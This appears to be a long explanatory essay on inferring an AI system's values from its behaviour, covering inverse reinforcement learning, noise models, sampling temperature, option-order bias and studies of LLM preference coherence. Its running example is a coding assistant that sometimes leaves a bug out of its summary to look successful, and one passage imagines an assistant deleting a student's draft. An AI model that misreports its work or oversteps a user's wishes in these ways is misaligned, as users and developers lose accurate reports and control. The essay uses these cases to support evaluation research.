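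Assuming that agents don't defeat their own aims is reasonable, but it removes only two rows of the table, the assistant that wants to stay silent and the one that hates whatever it does. It leaves the assistant that values nothing and the one that values whatever it does, and further rules against those would still leave the patchworks. The assumption also doesn't help us choose between honesty and a wish to look successful, since neither makes the assistant self-defeating.

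### Why the difference matters

The explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation as long as the planner stays the same, but developers often improve planners, so the difference matters in practice. If they made the assistant more competent without changing its values, the honesty explanation implies that it would report the bug in every run, while the reversed explanation implies that it would never report it.

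The difference also matters to anyone who acts on the inferred values. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the resulting purchases that people love the products. The purchases are consistent with a rational buyer who wants the product, but also with a buyer whose judgement the advertisement has overridden. A system that aims to satisfy people's preferences has a reason to show more of these advertisements only in the first case.

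### Looking inside the system

An AI developer has evidence that an observer of humans lacks, including the system's code, weights and training data. This is a good reason not to apply the theorem too broadly, because the theorem covers only what follows from the policy.

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how internal evidence could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. *Figuring out what Alice wants* explains that she may want money and expect to win, or be in love with Bob and expect to lose to him. Her algorithm could show which is true. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when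 it is below one half, she wants Bob to win.

This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong therefore distinguishes between white-box access, which reveals the algorithm, and *structured* white-box access, which also reveals what its parts mean. A complete wiring diagram doesn't show which part holds the beliefs and which holds the preferences. Choosing the simplest labelling doesn't solve this either, because it tends to reduce "beliefs" and "preferences" to wires and call the rest of the system an "action selector", which is the indifferent planner again.

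Armstrong proposes adding assumptions about preferences, such as that they change much more slowly than beliefs. A few such assumptions might be enough to find an agent's preferences, or beliefs, preferences and biases might be so entangled that even many examples don't separate them.

Some agents' values stay ambiguous even when we know exactly how the agents work. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier post by Armstrong, describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch back. The agent might value pressing the first button, in which case the switch overrides its will. It might value pressing the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch might change what it values. One commenter compared the agent to a retractable pen and suggested that it has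 no values.

Training data are useful evidence too. But when training scores only what a system does, an assistant that wants to report bugs and a reversed one that reports them by mistake earn the same score. To conclude that training produced the first kind, a developer needs a view about which mechanisms training tends to build. The developer can't get that view from the scores alone, though research on trained networks may well support it.

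### Attempts to supply the assumptions

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have mainly tried to make the assumed planner more realistic by manually adding known biases or by learning the planner from data.

Specifying people's biases by hand works well if they are the right biases. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. One who instead assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An AI assistant that reached the second conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

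A known bias can even reveal values that a perfectly rational agent's behaviour would not. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole whatever the rewards are worth. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows it is optimistic learns which reward it prefers.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn an unknown planner. They simulated agents in random 14-by-14 mazes. Some agents were perfectly rational and others were shortsighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a noisy version. The network learned from 8,000 policies on the assumption that an agent plans the same way in every maze. The researchers then planned perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned.

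Assuming a shared planner was not enough. When the network started from scratch, the inferred rewards earned about 0% of the maximum on average. The figure rose to about 85% when the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, which built in the assumption that the agents were close to rational. Giving the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes worked slightly better, at about 90%. With the same kind of network, assuming that every agent was noisily rational gave about 80%, and assuming perfect rationality gave 67%.

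The same experiment shows that accurate predictions of behaviour are poor evidence that a network has learned an agent's values. The researchers moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and asked each version of the network to predict what the agents would do. For perfectly rational agents, the best version that started from scratch predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for its counterpart with the head start, even though it had learned almost nothing about the agents' values. The pattern was similar for the biased agents.

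Shah and colleagues were not very optimistic about the method. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planning algorithm recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the networks, so the approximation reduced performance more than the flexibility improved it. Better networks might change that result. They recommend combining learning with known human biases. The agents were simulated and the mazes simple, so the results are weak evidence about real people or language models.

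*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the agent starts out making mistakes and learns to act well. In one version, the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. In another, its behaviour approaches that of a noisily rational agent. The paper proves that an observer can infer the agent's preferences with guaranteed accuracy in some of these settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

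### When the observer knows the bias exactly

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that every model of human behaviour, including any assumed planner, will contain some error, so researchers need to know whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred values. But even a perfectly accurate planner can leave it unclear what is a value and what is a mistake.

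Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show this for agents that discount the future inconsistently. Most formal work uses exponential discounting, which has a fixed discount factor γ. Human choices better fit *hyperbolic* discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, where k measures impatience. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never makes an agent reverse its preferences merely because time has passed.

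In their example, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for a reward of −16, and then receive a benefit worth 30. It can also go home instead of buying the membership or instead of exercising, for a reward of 0. With k at 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent prefers it to going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

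The agent's behaviour depends on how it handles this reversal. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would go home and never buys the membership. All three have the same reward function and discounting.

Suppose an observer knows that the agent is naïve, knows k, and knows exactly how noisy its choices are. The observer still can't tell whether the agent wants to get fit. Consider a second agent that gets 1 from buying a membership, loses 1 by exercising and gets nothing from the benefits. If this agent is also naïve and k is 1, it rates buying 1 better than going home and exercising 1 worse, just as the first agent does. The two agents therefore behave identically, including how often they make errors.

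The two agents would behave differently without the bias. With exponential discounting and γ at 0.9, the original plan is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the agent that values fitness would buy the membership and exercise. The other agent would still buy the membership and go home. Skipping the gym is therefore a failure of self-control for the first agent and a preference for the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment where each task ends after a limited number of steps, provided that the agent's discounting and the alternative discounting weight the next step differently relative to the present. Whatever the agent's true reward function is, another one then produces the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the alternative discounting. Therefore, even someone who knows exactly how an agent is biased cannot always work out what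 it would do without the bias.

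## What randomness in outputs hides and reveals

The coding assistant's errors look more like chance than the gym-goers' errors, which follow a pattern. On the same task, the assistant made a report 73 times and stayed silent 27 times. People also often choose differently when they face the same pair of options twice, and economists usually describe this with a *random utility model*. In this model, each option has a fixed value plus a random error that changes from one choice to the next, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) require the errors to average zero. The fixed values then represent the person's preference, and the errors represent everything else, such as misperception or passing changes of taste.

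Noisily rational choice is a random utility model whose errors follow a particular curve, the Gumbel distribution. Economists call it the logit model.

### Preference strength and consistency

For two options, the noisily rational rule simplifies to

log [P(report) / P(silence)] = β × [V(report) − V(silence)]

Statisticians call the left-hand side the *log-odds*. For this record it is log(73/27), or about 1. With only 100 runs, the 95% interval is roughly 0.6 to 1.4, which means a reporting rate between 64% and 81%.

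The observer therefore learns that the consistency parameter β times the value difference is about 1. A strong preference acted on erratically (a difference of 10 and a β of 0.1) fits the data exactly as well as a weak preference acted on reliably (a difference of 0.1 and a β of 10), so more runs would not show which one the assistant has.

This hardly matters within a single record. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes noisily rational choice with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, because the mistake only scales the inferred rewards up or down. It matters more when the observer compares records. If another assistant reports the bug 88% of the time, its log-odds of reporting it are 2. It may care about reporting twice as much as the first, or it may care equally and be twice as consistent. The same ambiguity arises when comparing one assistant's behaviour on two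 kinds of task. If it is more erratic in long sessions, it will seem to care less about honesty there.

In a language model, β also depends on the *sampling temperature*, which the operator controls. The model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the assistant must answer with a single token, "report" or "silent". Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so the reporting rate rises from 73% to about 88%, although the model hasn't changed. With a temperature close to zero, the assistant would report every time and look like a flawless agent.

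Temperature has less predictable effects on longer answers. Suppose an assistant has found a bug and can begin its summary in seven ways. One opening has a probability of 40% and leads to a summary that omits the bug, while the other six have 10% each and lead to summaries that report it. At the normal temperature, the assistant reports the bug 60% of the time. Halving the temperature for that first step favours the most likely opening, and the reporting rate falls to 27%. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to remove noise may therefore find the opposite of what the model usually does.

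### What wavering reveals

If an agent sometimes chooses an option it likes less, its error rates can show how strong its preferences are, whereas flawless choices show only their order. Suppose an assistant can describe a bug in detail, mention it in one line or leave it out. It picks the detailed description over the one-line mention 73% of the time, and the one-line mention over silence 88% of the time. These rates correspond to log-odds of about 1 and 2. If log-odds measure the difference in value between two options, mentioning the bug at all matters twice as much to the assistant as adding the detail. The assistant should then pick the detailed description over silence with log-odds of 3, or about 95% of the time. If an observer tests this and finds a rate of 80%, either the noise has a different form or the assistant's consistency varies between pairs.

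*Human irrationality* measured how much an observer gains from noise in an agent's choices. The researchers simulated agents in small random environments, with 64 candidate reward functions, and gave the observer the correct model of how each agent chose. Given enough data, noisily rational agents revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones did. They revealed the most at a β of about 10, where choices are noisy enough to expose the relative strengths of preferences but far from random. Most of the systematic biases they tested also helped the observer at some strength. The paper also proves that noisily rational behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative than perfectly rational behaviour.

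The inferred strengths depend on the assumed form of the noise, though often only slightly. The probit model, a common alternative to logit, uses errors from a normal distribution. With the numbers above, the larger gap is 1.9 times the smaller one under probit instead of 2, and the predicted rate for the remaining pair is 96% instead of 95%. The two models differ more for choices that are almost certain. Under logit, a preference that produces a 99.9% rate is about seven times as strong as one that produces a 73% rate, compared with about five times under probit.

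### When the noise is lopsided

Logit and probit models both assume that the noise is symmetric, meaning that errors in favour of an option are as likely as equally large errors against it. If the noise is asymmetric, an observer can conclude that a system prefers one option when it prefers the other.

Suppose that in 73% of runs the assistant sees a report as slightly useful, and reporting is worth 1 more than silence. In the other 27%, it happens to start its summary in a way that makes a report look like an admission of serious failure, and reporting is worth 4 less than silence. The assistant follows the better option in every run, so it reports 73 times in 100. But the average value difference is

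0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × (−4) = −0.35

The assistant's usual choice is the one with the lower average value. An observer who assumes symmetric noise concludes that it prefers reporting.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give a less contrived example. Someone chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a 1-in-20 chance of paying 20. Their attitude to risk varies evenly over a range from one occasion to the next. They take the certain payment on 60% of occasions, but on average they value the lottery slightly more, because they like it a lot when bold and dislike it only moderately when cautious.

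Without assumptions about the noise, choice rates therefore reveal no preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state this as a proposition, calling it well known among specialists but rarely stated. The preference depends on the average value difference, but a choice rate shows only how often that difference is above zero. For any rate below 100%, rare but large differences in the other direction can reverse the average. In the example above, a loss of more than 2.7 would be enough.

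If an assistant favours reporting in 73% of runs, it is reasonable to say that it prefers reporting most of the time. But the percentage doesn't show what the assistant would give up in order to report, and a developer needs to know that to predict how it will trade honesty against other aims.

When a language model gives a one-token answer at a known temperature, an observer doesn't have to guess the noise, because the software that draws the token follows the logit rule exactly. But the rule applies to the model's scores for tokens. To read those scores as values, the observer has to assume that a token's score rises in proportion to how much the model favours the outcome it represents, and knowing how the software draws tokens doesn't support that assumption.

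### What response times add

People take longer over close decisions than over easy ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this pattern to avoid assuming anything about the shape of the noise. They assume only that a choice is faster when the value difference at that moment is larger, whichever option it favours.

Suppose we could time the 100 runs in this sense. We would then check whether, at every moment, at least as many runs had ended in a report as in silence. In symbols, with F_r(t) as the share of reports that take no longer than t and F_s(t) as the same share for silences, the condition is

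F_s(t) ≤ (73/27) × F_r(t) for all t

If this holds, reporting has the higher average value, whatever the shape of the noise. The test works because rare but strong preferences for silence would produce very fast silences. In the example with values of 1 and −4, all 27 silences would come before the first report, so the condition would fail and the observer would rightly draw no conclusion.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the condition recovers the correct preference whenever the noise is symmetric, so someone who believes in logit loses nothing by using it. It also works for drift-diffusion models, in which a decision-maker gathers evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal a preference between two options that the observer never saw compared. When someone picks z over x slowly and z over y quickly, they must prefer z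 to x by less than they prefer z to y, so they prefer x to y. The observer judges speed by a percentile of the response times, and the choice rate determines which percentile. If someone picks z over x 73% of the time, the observer uses the time by which 27/73, or 37%, of those z choices have occurred.

An ordinary language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, so the time it takes to give a one-word answer doesn't show how close the decision was. The most promising substitute is the length of the chain of thought. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, asked 1,854 people and six reasoning models which of two invented social media posts more clearly broke a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models' chains of thought were 51% to 306% longer. The correlation between human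 times and chain-of-thought lengths was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged over types of offensive language. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) also finds that human response times correlate with the number of reasoning tokens on questions that ask for the best explanation of some facts.

These studies mainly compare different questions, but the test needs a link between speed and strength among repeated answers to the same question. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) comes closer because it sampled reasoning models 100 times on each question. Their shorter responses were more often correct, much as people often take longer when they make errors. Models without special training in reasoning showed no stable pattern. All of the questions had correct answers, so it is still unclear whether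 response length is linked to strength in choices between values.

Length also varies for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) shows that on mathematics problems, chains of thought that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are longer than those that begin with "To" or "First", even when the researchers force the opening word. This needn't ruin the test, since Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that extra noise in response times is usually harmless if it is independent of the preference. But if opening with "Okay" also made the assistant more likely to report the bug, the noise would no longer be independent, and the test could mislead.

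### How small errors in the model distort the inferred values

Nobody knows the exact form of the noise, so it matters how wrong an observer can be about it and still draw correct conclusions. Skalse and Abate find that this depends on what the observer wants to know. An observer who assumes noisily rational choice can still identify the best policies as long as the agent takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. If that observer wants the correct ranking of all policies, they can be wrong only about β. If the observer instead assumes perfect rationality, any error in that assumption can lead to a wrong answer to either question.

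Skalse and Abate prove that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred values. For example, an assistant that reports 50.1% of the time and one that reports 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but under noisily rational choice they have opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on reward functions like these, which are close to total indifference and which few real agents are likely to have. If an assistant reports 73% of the time, an error of one percentage point slightly changes the inferred strength of its preference but not the direction. The theorem is more of a concern for an assistant that weighs honesty and appearance almost equally.

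Errors about the environment or the agent's patience can distort the inferred values more. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a prize 100 steps later. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the prize is worth about 38,000, while one who assumes 0.89 infers about 115,000. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can, in the worst case, make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

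These are worst cases, and simulation results are more mixed. In *Human irrationality*, treating systematic biases as plain noise sometimes led to worse conclusions than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Knowing the type of bias was often enough to do better, even without knowing its exact strength. But in Shah and colleagues' mazes, treating biases as noise worked fairly well. How much a wrong noise model distorts the conclusions varies a lot between tasks, and an observer who sees only the behaviour can't measure this directly.

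### Sampling, wording and option order

Repetition averages out sampling noise, the only source of variation in the 100 runs. After enough runs, the observer can estimate closely how often the assistant reports the bug when it receives this prompt, but still doesn't know what it would do if the programmer had written "brief recap" instead of "short summary".

According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), more runs reduce sampling error and more rewordings reduce the error from wording, but the effects of the temperature, the model and the scoring method don't shrink unless the evaluator varies those too. An evaluator who runs each prompt only once can mistake sampling noise for an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10% and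 34% of the variance in outputs to differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt.

A model can answer a question the same way every time it is repeated, yet change its answer when the prompt is reworded. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models. They repeated one prompt ten times and tried 30 versions of it, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. With random sampling effectively switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer in every repeat. But when it was asked how justifiable homosexuality is, 25 of 29 prompt versions produced an answer other than its most common one.

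To judge whether such variation matters, Nguyen and Ahmad compute a ratio of noise to signal:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers over repeats, σ_prompt is the spread over prompt versions, and σ_culture is the spread between the average answers of different models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question combinations (42%). In those cases, running the survey once can't reliably show how a model differs from the others. A high ratio can mean that the model is unstable, but the ratio also rises when the models largely agree with one another.

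The order of the options can create a systematic lean that no amount of repetition removes. Suppose an evaluator turns the bug report into a question with two listed options and puts "report" first. The model reports 73% of the time. If a lean towards the first option simply adds to the log-odds, all of these models fit:

| Preference for reporting (log-odds) | Lean towards the first option (log-odds) | Reports when listed first | Reports when listed second |
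|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| −1 | 2 | 73% | 5% |

The last model prefers silence, but a million runs with "report" listed first would not show it. Swapping the options separates all four models.

Position biases of this size are common. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 picked one position up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed the bias. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a medical language model gave the same answer under all five orderings of the options for only 23.4% of questions. Other parts of the prompt can make the bias worse. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the same model chose option A for 76% of questions, although A was correct for 32.2%.

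Averaging over both orders is the usual remedy, but it can hide a preference when the model leans very strongly towards whichever option comes first. With a preference of 1 and a lean of 5, the model reports 99.8% of the time when "report" comes first and 2% when it comes second. The average is 51%, which looks like indifference. *Bits or permutations* (2026) therefore separates how often a model's answer changes with the order from how unevenly it favours particular letters. Across 41 model versions, answers changed more often when the models were more uncertain, while the unevenness followed their prior inclination towards certain letters. An answer that changes with the order may therefore mean that the model has little preference.

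Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found a similar link for moral verdicts. They gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Rerunning the same prompt changed the verdict in 4% to 13% of cases. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, hardly more than reruns alone would. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Changes to the instructions had the largest effect. Agreement was only 67.6% between formats that asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or moved the instructions to another part of the prompt.

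The verdicts that varied most on reruns were also the most likely to change when the story changed, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71 depending on the model. Random utility models predict this pattern. If a new wording adds 1 to the log-odds of a verdict, a verdict given 50% of the time rises to 73%, but one given 95% of the time rises only to 98%. An evaluator can use reruns, which take little effort, to find the cases where wording is likely to matter.

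*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) finds that switching between instructions that look essentially identical can shift a model's preferences, usually for no reason the researchers could identify. A change of wording may also carry information. When a story is retold in the third person, for example, it no longer comes from someone asking for reassurance, and a model might reasonably respond to that.

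Even a large difference in results between two ways of asking doesn't prove that the preference has changed. Suppose a model reports the bug 73% of the time in a direct choice, but rates reporting above silence only 58% of the time when it scores each option separately. The log-odds are 1 and 0.3, so the same preference would explain both results if scoring were about three times as noisy. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) make this argument about people, who often seem more cautious when choosing between gambles than when pricing them. Economists have taken this as evidence that people lack stable preferences. After allowing for noise, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of the experiments were compatible with stable preferences. But when they used richer data on individuals and assumed normally distributed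 noise, they rejected stability in about 80% of groups. They caution that any such rejection could be due to the assumptions about noise.

### One wavering disposition or several steady ones

If a system reports a bug in 73% of runs, it might have a single disposition that leaves the outcome uncertain every time. It might also have a mixture of steady dispositions, such as one to always report the bug and another to never report it, and something in the prompt or the sampling determines which one it acts on.

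If the wording decides, an evaluator can find out by both rewording and repeating the prompt. Let p_w be the reporting rate for wording w. The variance of the outcome then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of p_w across wordings + average of p_w(1 − p_w)

*Brittlebench* (2026) uses a version of this formula with an extra term for the difficulty of each test question. When the overall reporting rate is 73%, the total variance is always 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.2. All of it falls in the second part if every wording produces a report 73% of the time, and in the first part if 73% of wordings always produce a report and the rest never do.

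An AI system that reports in about 73% of runs might have a single wavering disposition, or steady dispositions that differ by wording. Running 100 wordings once each would give about 73 reports in both cases. Running 20 wordings 50 times each would easily separate them. With a single wavering disposition, sampling alone would spread the reporting rates for each wording mostly between 60% and 86%, while steady dispositions would put them near 0% or 100%.

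Comparing different wordings of the prompt won't reveal a mixture of dispositions if the mixture depends on chance events within a run, such as the first word of the chain of thought. The assistant would then report the bug in 73% of runs under every wording. The evaluator could instead plant two similar bugs in the task. If the assistant decides about each bug separately, it will report both in 53% of runs, only one in 39% and neither in 7%. If it settles into one disposition for the whole run, it will report both in 73% and neither in 27%. This evidence is imperfect, because an assistant that has mentioned one bug may mention the other just to be consistent.

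Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for mixtures of rankings in models' choices across many options. A mixture of consistent rankings can produce inconsistent overall preferences, as voting theorists have known for centuries. Suppose a model ranks three options as A, B, C in a third of runs, as B, C, A in another third, and as C, A, B in the rest. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A single ranking with symmetric noise cannot produce such a cycle.

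The researchers asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. They used four wordings, both orders, random labels and repeated samples. They then tested a rule that holds for any single ranking if the errors are independent and all follow the same distribution. If a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule much more than such errors would explain, even when the researchers held wording and order fixed. A statistical model with up to five rankings also usually matched or beat a single ranking at predicting the models' choices on unseen pairs.

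The test rules out a single ranking only under that assumption about the errors. Suppose the values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. If β is 3 for the pairs A–B and B–C, the model picks the better option 95% of the time. If A and C are harder to compare, and β is 1 for that pair, it picks A over C only 88% of the time. This breaks the rule, although there is one ranking and the noise is symmetric. Full cycles are stronger evidence, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that asymmetric noise can produce even those. Chawla and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a mixture from errors that are correlated across items.

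Their estimates suggest that mixtures are only part of the explanation. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, a single ranking fit best, even though the choices still broke the rule. Other estimates came close to the maximum of five rankings, where the method performed worse on artificial data. Several models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, a question of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. A mixture of rankings can therefore reflect unstable beliefs as well as competing values.

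## Whether an inconsistent system has values to find

A model whose choices shift between several rankings may have several sets of values, or it may have none. The methods described so far can't distinguish these cases, because they assume that there are values to infer. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm will return a reward function even for a record of coin tosses. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns in models' choices that a system without values would be unlikely to show.

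### One ranking for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, and each model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer. They averaged the answers over both orders of the options and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

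They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which the utility of each outcome varies around its own mean μ with its own variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time. If both variances are 0.25, it picks x 92% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models, and those models rarely preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Such cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted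 utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems.

Others have since found similar order in newer models. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, had GPT-5.1 choose between the scenarios in all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios. The choices were 99.78% transitive, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports that models largely obey the axioms of utility theory when they choose between investment portfolios. However, adding a third portfolio strictly worse than one already on offer changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Under the noisily rational rule, those odds should depend only on the original two portfolios.

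These results seem to conflict with those of Chawla and colleagues, who found that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed errors could explain the choices of the models they tested. This is partly because a cycle test uses only which option wins most often, while Chawla and colleagues also considered the size of the majorities. The Thurstonian model also allows errors to differ between outcomes, and a single ranking with such errors can fail Chawla and colleagues' test.

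Some of the fitted values were alarming. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve for each country to the utility of saving N lives:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a), so it depends on how strongly the model responds to the number of lives as well as on which country it favours. If b₁ − b₂ is 1, the rate is about 2.7 when a is 1 and about 10 when a is 0.43. A model that responds only weakly to the number of lives can therefore have an extreme exchange rate even if it favours one country only mildly.

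### What forced choices leave out

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with GPT-4o, using two rating scales. On the four-point scale, GPT-4o had to lean towards one country, and its answers produced a ranking of the 11 countries. The five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair.

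They also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. In another test, models rated cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Asking the models to explain their rating before giving it changed the results considerably for some values, especially long-term versus short-term orientation.

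The two groups measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's forced choices, averaged over repetitions and both orders, fit one ranking. They checked that this ranking remained stable across translation into six other languages, typing errors, new option labels and different phrasings, but the model always had to choose. Khan and colleagues changed which answers were available. They also averaged ratings instead of computing exchange rates, as they point out. A model's average ranking can be stable even if its individual answers depend on the format.

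Transitive choices show that something puts the outcomes in order, but that need not be how much the system favours them. Someone who thinks all charities are equally good might, when forced to choose, always name the more familiar one. Their choices would be transitive, and a utility function would predict them very well, but it would measure familiarity rather than how good they think each charity is.

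But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent. Developers have good reason to train a model to say that all lives are equally valuable, and a model could learn to say so while still favouring some countries in other decisions. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. They also argue that models which always answer "A" may be expressing indifference, since averaging over both orders of the options makes the utilities fit better. We have no special reason to think either format reveals the model's real preference. A better test is whether the ranking predicts anything besides answers to the questions that produced it.

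Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether coherence carries over to slightly different outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes based on those in *Utility Engineering*, wrote three better and three worse versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. They counted how often the model's preference for an outcome never fell as the outcome improved. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence didn't simply increase with scale.

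Under this standard, a model fails if its preference dips even slightly anywhere in the seven versions, but a model that doesn't respond to the improvements at all passes, because its preference never falls. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of a model's behaviour its values explain, but they show that fitting one fixed list of outcomes well doesn't guarantee sensible choices about close variants.

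A model's preferences can also change with its task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared the choices of five models across five deployment contexts, such as writing a news article or a video script, and found substantial shifts. It describes the preferences as "a context-indexed family of stances, not a single fixed system". Mazeika and colleagues had found little change when they placed their questions after long software-engineering logs, but they changed only the text before the question. The later study changed the task in which the model made its choice.

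### Stated preferences, choices and effort

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they express in response to general questions with their decisions in detailed scenarios. By this standard, the answers in *Utility Engineering* are mostly stated preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. The model says which outcome it would prefer, but nothing happens as a result.

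The gap between the values a model states and those its choices reveal depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from asking the model to compare the values directly, and the other from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tests, the correlation between the rankings varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the direct questions, Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7. When they could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

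Mahajan and colleagues left out the neutral answers when they ranked the values. This removes weak preferences from the direct comparisons, but it can leave very few dilemmas for building the second ranking. The low correlations in the last condition are therefore weak evidence that the models act against their stated values. Answering "depends" isn't necessarily evasive, because someone who thinks that privacy matters more than truthfulness in some cases and less in others can have definite values without a general ranking of the two.

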